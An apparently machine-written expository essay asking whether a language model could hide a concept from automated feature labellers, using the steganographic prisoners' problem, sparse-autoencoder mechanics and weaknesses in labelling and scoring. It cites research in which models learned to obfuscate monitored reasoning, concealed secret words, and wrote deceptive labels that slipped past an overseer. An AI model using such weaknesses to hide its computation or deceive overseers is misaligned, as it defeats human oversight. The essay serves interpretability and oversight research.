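# Can a model hide its meaning from an automated feature labeller, as steganography hides data?

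## Hidden messages and automatically labelled features

Automated feature labelling describes the inside of a language model in ordinary words. Researchers record the numbers that one model, the subject, computes as it processes text, and split them into components called features. A second language model, the labeller, writes a description of each feature, often only a few words long, based on passages where the feature is active. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message so that nobody notices there is one. The question for oversight is whether a subject could similarly represent and use a concept while the labeller's descriptions leave it out or call it something else.

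Descriptions are sometimes wrong even when nobody is hiding anything. *SAEExplainer* (2026), a paper on training better labellers, gives a small example. An existing labeller had described feature 31936 of one model as "third-person singular verbs", a sensible but false guess. The feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, and new text written to fit the verb description did not activate it. An auditor who searched the descriptions for films or hatred would have missed the feature. Whether a network could come to produce such errors systematically, about something that matters, depends a good deal on what a feature is.

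### From activations to features

A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer the token's current state is a list of numbers, its activation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, worked with Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google whose activations have 3,584 entries. A single entry may respond to several things at once, so researchers look for directions in the space of activations instead, and treat each direction as standing for one concept. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page offers beginners the picture of a detector that lights up when the model recognises its concept. In symbols, an activation h is a weighted sum,

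h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present.

A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network represents more features than that, so some directions overlap and a reading of one feature picks up traces of others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features stored in one number. Each feature is 0 or 1 and is on with probability p, independently of the other, and the stored number is h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means the first feature is on, −1 means the second is on, and 0 means neither is. This rule fails only when both are on, because they cancel, which happens with probability p². For p = 0.01 that is one token in ten thousand, and a reader who applies the rule recovers about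 99% of the variance in each feature. A reader limited to linear formulas (multiply h by one constant and add another) recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are.

So one reader can recover nearly everything from the same number that yields half to another, even though nothing is concealed. Shi and colleagues conclude that a poor score from a linear reader does not show that a feature is absent. Other limits apply to every reader. If three feature directions are evenly spaced around a plane, a suitable reader can recover any one feature exactly when the other two are off. But if all three are equally active, they sum to zero, and no reader can distinguish that from all three being off.

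With a trained network, nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder estimates them. It is a small network with two halves, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f, with σ setting the small ones to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ by adding up the matching directions, the columns of W_dec, in proportion to those strengths. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀, which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ for each nonzero feature. The result is a dictionary of directions, very few of which are active on any one token. The dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models have from about 16,000 to a million entries, of which roughly 10 to 150 are active at a time.

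Neither term of that sum measures meaning. An expert in Kim and colleagues' study found a feature that fired on "station", "static" and "Stanford", apparently on every word beginning with "sta" except "state", and a neighbouring feature that fired only on "state". Each description was accurate on its own, but the boundary between the features was arbitrary. Somebody watching only the "sta" feature would have wrongly concluded, when it did not fire on "state", that no word beginning with "sta" was present. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and warn, for similar reasons, against equating an inactive feature with absent information.

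Researchers automate the labelling because models have too many features for people to label by hand. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) gives the size of modern dictionaries as 100,000 to 10 million features per model. The experts in Kim and colleagues' study averaged 45 to 56 seconds just to judge whether the existing descriptions of a feature fitted it. At a minute each, 100,000 features would take one person about ten months of full-time work, and 10 million would take about eighty years. So a language model writes the descriptions, and people see only a small sample of them. Usually another model, the scorer, tests each description by using it to predict where the feature is active.

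### The prisoners' problem

In 1983, Gustavus Simmons introduced what became the standard story in the modern study of steganography. In Anderson's version, in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. Every message between them passes through the warden, Willy, who will put them both in solitary confinement if he sees anything encrypted. They therefore need steganography, which hides the existence of a message, because encryption hides only its content.

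Alice hides her message by altering something harmless, called the cover, and Bob recovers the message with a key they share. In one of Anderson's illustrations, Alice writes an ordinary letter and uses a keyed function to turn each sentence into a single bit. About half the sentences give the wrong bit, so she rewords them until they give the right one. Willy sees only an ordinary letter. Anderson assumes, as cryptographers do, that Willy knows the method and lacks only the key. To be safe, Alice needs her altered letters to have the same distribution as unaltered ones, and Willy can detect hidden messages only as well as he can model ordinary letters.

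The story illustrated a real arms-control problem. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report information such as the number of missiles without revealing their locations, but each side had to consider what else the other's sensors might secretly transmit. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons summarised the 1983 paper's finding that some of the r bits used to authenticate each message could instead carry hidden information, leaving the visible message unchanged but weakening authentication. Under reasonable conditions, even detecting that the hidden channel existed could be as hard as breaking the underlying cryptographic algorithm.

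A passive warden only reads messages and raises the alarm, while an active warden may alter them, as American postal censors did in the Second World War. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?"

In *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, Ker (2010) calls a cover a "stego object" once Alice has embedded her message in it. The observer has to tell whether she is looking at a cover or a stego object. These roles carry over to a labelled network, whose weights are the numbers that training has fixed.

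| Role | In the prison | In a labelled network |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Alice | The subject's earlier layers |
| Receiver | Bob | The subject's later layers |
| Message | The escape plan | A concept that the later layers use |
| Cover | A harmless letter | The subject's ordinary activations |
| Key | The secret Alice and Bob share | The subject's weights |
| Warden | Willy | The labeller |

### Where the match is loose

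In a neural network, the sender and receiver are early and late layers of the same model. Training adjusts them together, so they don't need to agree on a key, and hiding a message requires no intent. There is also no separate, harmless message to hide it in. An activation has no purpose apart from its effect on later layers, so "cover" can only mean the distribution of activations when they don't carry the concept in question. To learn that distribution, an auditor needs a comparison, such as a copy of the model from before training introduced the concept.

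An auditor, however, is far better off than Willy, because the model's files contain the whole key. Having the weights is far from understanding what they do, and a labeller that sees only text passages and activation strengths doesn't use them. But the auditor can also change one feature and see at once whether the subject model behaves differently. Lamsiyah and colleagues make this edit carefully by replacing the activation h with h + D(z′ − z), where z is the list of feature strengths, z′ is the altered list and D is the dictionary of directions. This changes the chosen feature and preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

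The test can still mislead in both directions. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and others in which an edit changed a model's answer by sending a signal through a previously dormant pathway, so the edit's success did not show how the model normally worked. Conversely, removing a feature that the network does use may change nothing if a second pathway carries the same information.

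Alice can also adapt over time, wording each letter to suit the day's message and sending no hidden messages if Willy grows suspicious. But training fixes a network's code, and the same weights then process every input. The auditor can run the subject model on as much text as the budget allows, and Anderson points out that more covertext lets a warden estimate its statistics better, which lowers the rate at which Alice can safely hide information. The code can adapt to the warden only if training continues and the warden's verdicts influence it.

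Willy, the warden, wants to know whether a letter hides anything, whereas an automated labeller looks for what a set of passages has in common. In the usual pipeline, no component checks for concealment. Fooling the labeller may therefore be much easier than fooling Willy, and it would be correspondingly weaker evidence that a model can hide its meaning.

### Four cases that are easy to confuse

A feature's description can be wrong by accident, because of training pressure on the model being studied, because a developer planted a secret, or because of the labeller itself. Someone reading the description may not be able to tell these causes apart.

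The best-documented mismatches between features and their labels are accidental. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested labels using Serbian, which has two native scripts, Latin and Cyrillic, with an exact conversion between them. Using 300 sentences, Karne selected features of Gemma-3-27B that had topic descriptions and fired on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase. At the deepest layer tested, these features missed a reworded English sentence 7.3% of the time, the Serbian Latin version 25.6% and the Serbian Cyrillic version 34.6%. The descriptions did not indicate these gaps. For example, a feature described as "political leaders" fired on a sentence about a leader's advice to developing countries in every form except Serbian Cyrillic, and one described as "diseases and conditions" did not fire on the Serbian Latin version of a sentence about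 infectious diseases.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives an older example, a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A description that covered every "stop" still scored well.

Such accidents can come from the autoencoder as well as the labeller. In Kim and colleagues' study, three experts each judged about a hundred features by hand, and a classifier extended each expert's judgements to the whole dictionary of 16,384 features. For each expert, more than 7,000 features ended up in a class for those with no coherent pattern, and at most 1,430 in a class for those with a pattern the labeller had missed. The counts are rough because the classifier was rather inaccurate, but the autoencoder was the main cause in all three experts' results.

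Training pressure can push a network towards whatever the observer fails to see. According to *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026), earlier experiments showed that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning teaches the model to obfuscate the reasoning that the monitor penalises. They did not show that the model was still computing with what it had suppressed. That evidence concerns text, and extending it to activations is an inference: a developer who rewarded a model for having agreeable feature descriptions would be applying the same pressure to its activations, and could produce a code without intending to.

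A developer can also put a secret in deliberately. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game around a hidden word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then questioned an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. While copies that had learned to give hints were doing so, an oracle trained only on the original model named the exact word 93% of the time. Copies trained to refuse were harder to read. The researchers could also compare a copy with the original model, much as an analyst might compare a file containing hidden data with the unaltered file. When they subtracted the original model's average activation from that of a hinting copy, the secret word ranked high among the words that the difference pointed to. The secrets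 were therefore poorly hidden in the activations, although the text concealed them well. But the copies had not been trained to hide from an oracle, so we can't infer from this result how well a code planted for that purpose would stay hidden.

A labeller can deceive even if the subject model hides nothing. *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín, 2025) shows that language models can write deceptive feature descriptions that contain hidden information, get past an overseeing model and score about as well as reference descriptions. In terms of the prisoners' problem, the labeller is Alice, the description is the cover and the overseer is Willy. The experiment gives a reason to distrust labellers, but it doesn't show what a subject model could hide from an honest one.

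Honest oracles can also have odd gaps. Bersia and Gaintseva trained further oracles on the activations of the word-hiding copies, expecting each to specialise in its own copy's secret. They tested the oracles on copies that gave hints and had trained only on the game. Across all kinds of prompt, the oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on copies with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on copies with the same secret. The word could still be decoded from inside this last group of oracles, but they had learned to leave it out of their answers.

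## How an automated labeller describes a feature and scores the description

Automated labelling began with neurons, the individual units of a network. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and write a short description of what the passages had in common. A model then tried to predict the neuron's activity from the description alone, and the description was scored by how closely the predictions matched the actual activity. OpenAI's summary under the same title reports that, across all 307,200 neurons, over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and the vast majority scored poorly.

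In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to sparse autoencoders and released the code. They estimated that describing a million features costs $200. Checking the descriptions with a test called detection costs about $5,900 per million features at their prices.

The example here is one of their features, which fires on "buffer" in several senses and on other words for things that keep two other things apart, but also on "buff" and "Buffy".

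### What the dictionary leaves out

A sparse autoencoder has to find the buffer feature before a labeller can describe it. The autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ of an activation x is inexact, and the remainder e = x − x̂ isn't part of any feature, so no description covers it. The subject model's later layers still receive this remainder.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, measure how much the remainder matters by feeding the later layers x̂ in place of x. On a passage z the gap is

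|ℓ(M; z) − ℓ(S∘M; z)|,

where ℓ is the error in predicting the next token, M is the intact model and S∘M is the model running on the rebuilt activation. An average gap near zero means that the remainder rarely matters for ordinary text. It could still matter a great deal on the few passages where the model uses some unusual concept, because those passages hardly move the average.

The fraction of variance explained is an even looser guide. It is 0 if x̂ is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if x̂ is exact. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations so they would know the true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them to make each activation. Then they trained autoencoders of four designs, each with 3,200 dictionary entries and a target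 of 20 active at a time, and looked for the true directions in the dictionaries.

When every feature was equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 features, and one of the three came close to only 3. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every input, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. These percentages may not carry over to real networks, whose features are neither random nor independent. But a rare concept contributes little to total variance, so training on reconstruction does little to make the autoencoder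 use a dictionary entry for it.

A dictionary can also contain a concept but divide it badly between features, as with the "sta" feature that skipped "state". The labeller cannot detect this because it works on one feature at a time. Kim and colleagues looked for such arbitrary splits by comparing pairs of features with similar directions. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, with a default cut-off of 0.40. Their three experts ended up with 57, 18 and 42 split features out of 16,384. Arbitrary splits between similar directions therefore seem uncommon, though the search would have missed a concept divided between dissimilar ones.

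### Which passages the labeller sees

Next, researchers run the subject on a large sample of text and record where each feature fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, mostly web text, in stretches of 256. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, on average 15% of a layer's features never fired in this sample and 30% fired no more than 200 times. Longer stretches of 1,024 tokens reduced the share that never fired to 5%, and text closer to the autoencoder's training data reduced it to 1%. A feature that fires only in unusual circumstances, such as late in a long document, may look the same as one that never fires.

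The labeller then receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each. If a feature depends on text from before a passage begins, the labeller won't see that text. Paulo and colleagues left such features for future work.

The description depends heavily on which 40 passages the labeller gets. For the buffer feature, the passages where it fired most strongly led to a description of "the concept of a buffer" as something that separates or protects, with examples from physical barriers, chemistry and data processing. Passages from the feature's whole range of strengths led to a broader description that also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". On test passages from the whole range, the narrow description scored 0.74 for detection and 0.80 for fuzzing, while the broad one scored 0.93 and 0.95. Both tests are scored from 0 to 1, and guessing would score 0.5. An auditor with only the narrow description would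 not have expected the feature to fire on the television title "Buffy".

Sampling passages from across a feature's activation range can also make its description worse. Another feature fired most strongly on food, often leftovers. The labeller wrote a description about food when it was given only the top passages, and this scored 0.89 for both detection and fuzzing. Its description from the whole range was a vague one about tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 for detection and 0.57 for fuzzing.

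The passages that activate a feature most strongly are not enough to determine what it means. Suppose the top 40 all exceed some activation t, and a second feature matches the first above t but behaves quite differently below it. The labeller would receive the same 40 passages for both features and have no basis for describing them differently. Anything it writes about weaker activations is extrapolation. The top passages also change with the text that researchers search. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) credits this point to *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021).

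A labeller can miss part of what a feature does even when the model isn't hiding anything. Suppose a network used a feature's weak activations for one purpose and its strong activations for another. If researchers showed the labeller only the passages that activated the feature most strongly, it would describe only the second purpose.

### Forty passages in one phrase

The prompt in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline marks the tokens on which the feature fired and lists how strongly it fired on each. Its instructions are to keep the description short, give a single interpretation rather than list several, and leave out uninformative examples. These instructions make the labels readable, but they also lead the labeller to omit information. The labeller can easily treat a passage that doesn't fit the main pattern as uninformative, and it has to describe a feature with two unrelated meanings in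 one phrase.

Labellers also miss obvious patterns. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) lists a feature whose three strongest passages all contain the token "lat", in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". The labeller, a version of Llama 3.1 70B, described the feature as "common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". The feature came from a network whose layers the researchers had filled with random numbers, so it could not have learned to hide anything.

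A stronger labeller may not help much. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those by Llama 3.1 70B, although they had tuned their prompts for Llama. They also found that both models' descriptions were similar to those written by a person.

Some facts about a feature are not in the passages. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences, and the passages would look the same either way. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its description scored only 0.6 for detection. Researchers have to change the feature and watch the output to tell such cases apart, because records of when a feature fires do not in general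 determine what changing it would do, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In the last step a scorer uses the description to predict the feature's behaviour on text that the labeller did not see. Bills and colleagues' original test is simulation. The scorer predicts a strength sₜ for every token t, and researchers compare these predictions with the true activations aₜ by the Pearson correlation,

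r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(sₜ − s̄)²],

where ā and s̄ are averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means that predicted and true strengths rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Only the pattern counts, so a scorer that doubles every strength loses nothing.

Simulation is expensive, because the scorer has to assess every token. Paulo and colleagues replaced it with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scorer reads a whole passage and says whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer says whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen grades such answers by balanced accuracy,

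BA = ½ (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected),

which is 0.5 for a scorer that guesses and also for one that always gives the same answer.

Paulo and colleagues test each description on 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones, with ten active passages from each tenth of the feature's range. Because the two groups are the same size, accuracy equals balanced accuracy. The narrow buffer description would score 0.74, for example, if the scorer accepted 50 of the active passages and rejected 98 of the inactive ones, since ½(0.50 + 0.98) = 0.74. Across features, the scorer was likewise better at rejecting inactive passages when it used descriptions based on top passages, but it missed more of the weakly active ones.

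Misses of this kind are common in later work too. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median scores of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, close to those of Paulo and colleagues. The underlying precision averaged 0.85 and recall 0.64. The scorer was usually right when it accepted an item, but it missed more than a third of the items on which the feature was active. For someone searching descriptions for a dangerous concept, misses matter more than false alarms, and a single accuracy figure combines the two.

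One description can score very differently on different tests. Paulo and colleagues' labeller described one feature as verbs that link a subject to additional information. That description scored 0.90 for fuzzing, because a marked "is" clearly fits it, but 0.43 for detection, because such verbs appear in nearly every passage. A description of web addresses containing query parameters scored 0.97 for fuzzing but 0.19 for simulation, where the scorer had to work out which part of the address activated the feature. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of 81 descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

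All of these scores depend on the inactive passages. Most features fire on less than 0.1% of text, so a randomly chosen inactive passage usually has nothing to do with the description and is easy to reject. A feature that fires only on "don't stop" can therefore be described as "stop" and still score well, because few random passages contain "stop" at all. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, adds that simulation favours recall, which helps overly broad descriptions score well.

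Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a feature's description. They consider evidence weak if it comes only from selected passages that activate the feature, and moderate if the description correctly predicts which unseen passages are active and which are inactive. For stronger evidence, they want counterexamples, hard negatives (inactive passages that closely resemble active ones), and a description that separates the feature from similar features. Some newer labellers are agents that test their own hypotheses or revise a description after seeing counterexamples. OpenAI had already found in 2023 that asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and then revising the description raised scores.

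How strictly a description is tested greatly affects how well it scores. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested neuron descriptions that GPT-4 had written, treating each one as a claim that the neuron fires on all text that mentions the concept and on no other text. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates.

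### How much of a score comes from the description

A score also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of passages, the labeller and the wording of the description. They tested two models and aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment. On the smaller model, the draw of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the design of the autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. For simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

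Average scores moved much less, so the problem would not be visible in a paper that reports only averages. Detection was the most stable of the four scores tested, and fuzzing was unreliable under every kind of variation. Rewording a description hardly changed its simulation or detection score, which suggests that these two scores depend on meaning when everything else stays fixed.

Chen asked how well one can score without the description. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. In an active passage, the code that builds these tests marks only tokens that reach at least 30% of the passage's peak activation. In an inactive passage, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number per active passage on which the feature fires at all, rounded up. Inactive passages therefore have more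 marked tokens, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 in active passages.

Chen's rule classifies a passage as "inactive" if it has exactly that fixed number of marks, and as "active" otherwise. It uses neither the description nor the text, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, against 0.838 for the language models that had scored the same runs. Applying the rule requires knowing the fixed number. A version that uses only the marks in a run reached 0.905, and on 500 further features it reached 0.902 against the models' 0.844. On 27 runs from a Gemma model, its advantage was too uncertain to establish.

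Simulation has a similar weakness. OpenAI's test sets mix a neuron's strongest passages with random ones, so much of the correlation can come from knowing which passages are active overall. For 400 of the neurons, Chen predicted that every token in a passage would have that passage's true average activation. These predictions scored 0.288 without distinguishing between tokens in a passage, while GPT-4's token-by-token predictions had scored 0.160.

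Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original models, evidently did not use the shortcut of counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that marks in active and inactive passages followed the same pattern, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance, while Llama's changed by only 0.001. The other model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed some sign of using a different shortcut. The stored passages are centred on the feature's peak, and Gemini accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the central token was unmarked, though those passages may also have been harder to judge.

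To test whether a scorer can use a description, Chen cut windows of 64 tokens from ordinary web text, with the peak activation at a random position. A commercial model called Jev, which chooses among listed options instead of writing text, then predicted activations for 49 features. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it was given the real description, and 0.013 when it was given one shuffled in from elsewhere. For an open model with 8 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. These correlations can't be compared with the balanced accuracies above, but the gap between real and shuffled descriptions shows that descriptions carry information about when features fire, which the 0.838 alone did not show.

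Chen did not show that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong. Jev's ranking of the 49 features on the stored passages correlated at 0.732 with its ranking on the natural windows. But the test for harm to rankings was weak. When Chen planted an artificial cue in half of a set of 43 features, the test gave a positive result in none of 200 trials.

### Good scores from random parts

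Another way to check a score is to remove what it supposedly measures. Heap and colleagues took open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on both the trained and the random versions, then had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder and score the descriptions. As a control, they also gave a trained model random noise in place of each token's usual starting vector.

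The control scored near chance, as it should. The random networks scored much closer to the trained ones than to the control, especially at the larger sizes, but their features were simpler. Many fired on a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers", and unlike the trained model's features, they did not become more varied in deeper layers. A random network still turns each word into its own consistent pattern of numbers, and an autoencoder can pick that pattern out. The labeller then describes it correctly, so the score is high even though the network has learned nothing.

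Korznikov and colleagues left the subject model, Gemma-2-2B, intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. One baseline froze the dictionary's directions at their random starting values and trained the rest of the autoencoder. Another kept the encoder's weights random, which largely determines in advance the contexts in which each feature fires. The mildest baseline trained the directions too, but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point. In a single run, the baselines scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The baselines explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained autoencoders.

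The mildest baseline is less random than it sounds, because it leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its start can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that start, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A wholly untrained dictionary did badly in Paulo and colleagues' tests, with median scores of 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection. A trained one scored 0.76 and 0.74, and random descriptions scored 0.51.

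So the scores do respond to training, but they test only whether someone can describe when a feature fires. An activation reflects the text that produced it, and many ways of dividing it will give pieces that fire on recognisable text. The subject model may not compute with those pieces. A dictionary could have excellent scores and still split a concept that the later layers use as a unit.

### A diagnosis of 16,384 features

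Kim and colleagues' DECODE system is meant to find where labelling goes wrong. For each feature, it collects descriptions from three labellers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), scores each description by three methods and shows an expert 20 active passages from across the feature's range. The expert first looks for arbitrary splits between similar features, then judges whether the descriptions fit the passages and, if they don't, decides what went wrong. The fault lies with the labeller if the descriptions missed a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix, or a context, such as a shared topic or tone, and with the autoencoder if the passages seem to have nothing in common.

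The table gives the counts for the whole dictionary, including the features that the classifier sorted.

| Class | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary split | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed surface pattern | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| No coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

By this count, roughly half of the features have a good description. The experts agree on that share and on the size of the last class, but disagree widely on the two kinds of labeller error. Kim and colleagues checked the results against a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had labelled with help from a language model. They used macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the classes so that rare ones count as much as common ones, and has a maximum of 1. The experts' labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's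 only 0.23 to 0.29, so the table is a poor guide to any single feature.

Kim and colleagues also sorted the features using only thresholds on the automated scores. This method identified only 10% of the reference features that had no coherent pattern, and classed 58% of them as well explained. The experts identified 67% to 87% of these features. They made little use of the scores, and one expert ignored the scores altogether.

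Human judges can also miss patterns. One expert marked the labellers' description of feature 10361, which used the word "missing", as faulty after finding few passages that matched. On a closer look, the expert found the pattern in different wording, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the verdict.

The same difficulty affects the class for features with no coherent pattern. A feature belongs there if a person reads its passages and sees nothing they have in common. OpenAI noted in 2023 that a neuron might represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. A feature like that would look like noise to both the labeller and the expert, and DECODE has no class for it.

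## How many features short descriptions can tell apart

An accurate description may not tell a reader which feature it belongs to, because the same few words may be true of a hundred features. The evidence a labeller receives and the number of different descriptions it writes both limit how many features it can tell apart, however capable it is.

### The limit set by the evidence

Call the concept that a feature stands for C, the evidence the labeller receives X, and the description it writes D. The mutual information I(C; D) is the number of bits by which reading D reduces a reader's uncertainty about C, on average. If the labeller learns about C only through X, the data-processing inequality holds:

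I(C; D) ≤ I(C; X).

A description cannot carry more information about the concept than the evidence does. The labeller can lose some of that information, but it cannot add any through reasoning or general knowledge. Knowing about cookery, for example, helps it recognise recipes in the passages but doesn't reveal which features fire on recipes.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a feature for recipes also fires on a certain rare phrase, and considers yes and no equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. Suppose too that, if the answer is yes, one in a thousand of the passages that activate the feature contain the phrase. A labeller that receives 40 of these passages at random then has about a 4% chance of getting one with the phrase. The passages therefore carry about 0.02 bits of information about the auditor's question, and a description based on them can carry no more. If the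 labeller receives only the 40 passages that activate the feature most strongly, and the phrase activates it too weakly to appear among them, neither the passages nor the description carries any information about the question.

A second labeller doesn't help if it works from the same passages, because the inequality also applies to the two descriptions together. Karne collected labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini, and both gave "diseases and conditions" for the feature that did not fire on a Serbian sentence about infectious diseases. Kim and colleagues treat agreement among labellers as a sign of reliability but acknowledge that it may reflect shared biases. Shared gaps in the evidence would also produce agreement.

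To raise the limit, researchers have to give the labeller more evidence. In *SAEExplainer*, they add the feature's direction to the labeller's own activations at a placeholder word. Two features in a dictionary almost never have exactly the same direction, so the direction is enough to identify the feature, although the labeller still has to interpret it.

### The limit set by counting

Pick a feature F at random from a dictionary of N. Identifying it takes log₂ N bits. Let A be its description, and suppose the labeller uses k distinct descriptions across the dictionary. Each feature has exactly one description, so the information that A carries about F equals the entropy of A, which is largest when all k descriptions are equally common:

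I(F; A) = H(A) ≤ log₂ k.

For example, identifying one feature in a dictionary of 16,384 takes 14 bits. A labeller that uses 1,024 descriptions supplies at most 10 of those bits, and the other 4 are needed to choose among the 16 features that, on average, share each description.

Here k is the number of descriptions the labeller actually uses, which can be large even if each description is short. Three words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can form a billion strings, or about 30 bits, while distinguishing ten million features takes only about 23. Most of those strings are nonsense, and most of the rest would be false for any given feature. Given these numbers, shared descriptions seem to result at least as much from labellers' preference for broad, familiar phrases as from short labels, which McCann argues make them inevitable.

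### 722 features and 235 descriptions

McCann calls the problem descriptive collision. To measure it, McCann used descriptions that people had written for *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). The collection covers 722 features but has only 235 distinct descriptions, averaging just under three words.

Identifying one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits, and 235 descriptions could supply at most 7.88. They supply less, because the annotators used some far more often than others. If n_a features share description a, the information is

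I(F; A) = log₂ N − Σ (n_a/N) log₂ n_a = 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits.

The most common description, "plural nouns", covers 101 features and accounts for (101/722) × log₂ 101 = 0.93 bits of the missing 2.85. 593 features (82.1%) share their description with at least one other, and the remaining 129 each have a unique description. The ten most common descriptions cover 38.9% of the collection.

The same counts show how often a reader could identify a feature from its description alone. A randomly chosen feature has description a with probability n_a/N, and the reader can then only guess among n_a candidates. The chance of guessing correctly is

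Σ (n_a/N) × (1/n_a) = k/N = 235/722,

or about one in three. No strategy does better. Without a description the chance would be 1 in 722, so the descriptions help a great deal. But the average combines 129 features that a reader would identify every time with 101 that a reader would get right once in 101 tries.

The annotators often knew more than they put in their descriptions. In separate notes, they recorded that some of the "plural nouns" features fired in algebra or in several languages, and that others predicted "are" or "were". Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had notes containing hedges such as "mostly" or "except". A pipeline that stores only the short description loses these distinctions even when the labeller has noticed them.

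### Would a whole dictionary look like this?

The collection pools features from many layers of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. An auditor normally knows which model and layer a feature comes from, which would separate some of the features that share a description. Of the 106 descriptions that annotators used more than once, 60 spanned at least two layers. Each of the other 46 was used within a single layer, so knowing the layer wouldn't help separate those features. All ten features described as "she" came from the same component of the same layer, and so did all nine described as "he".

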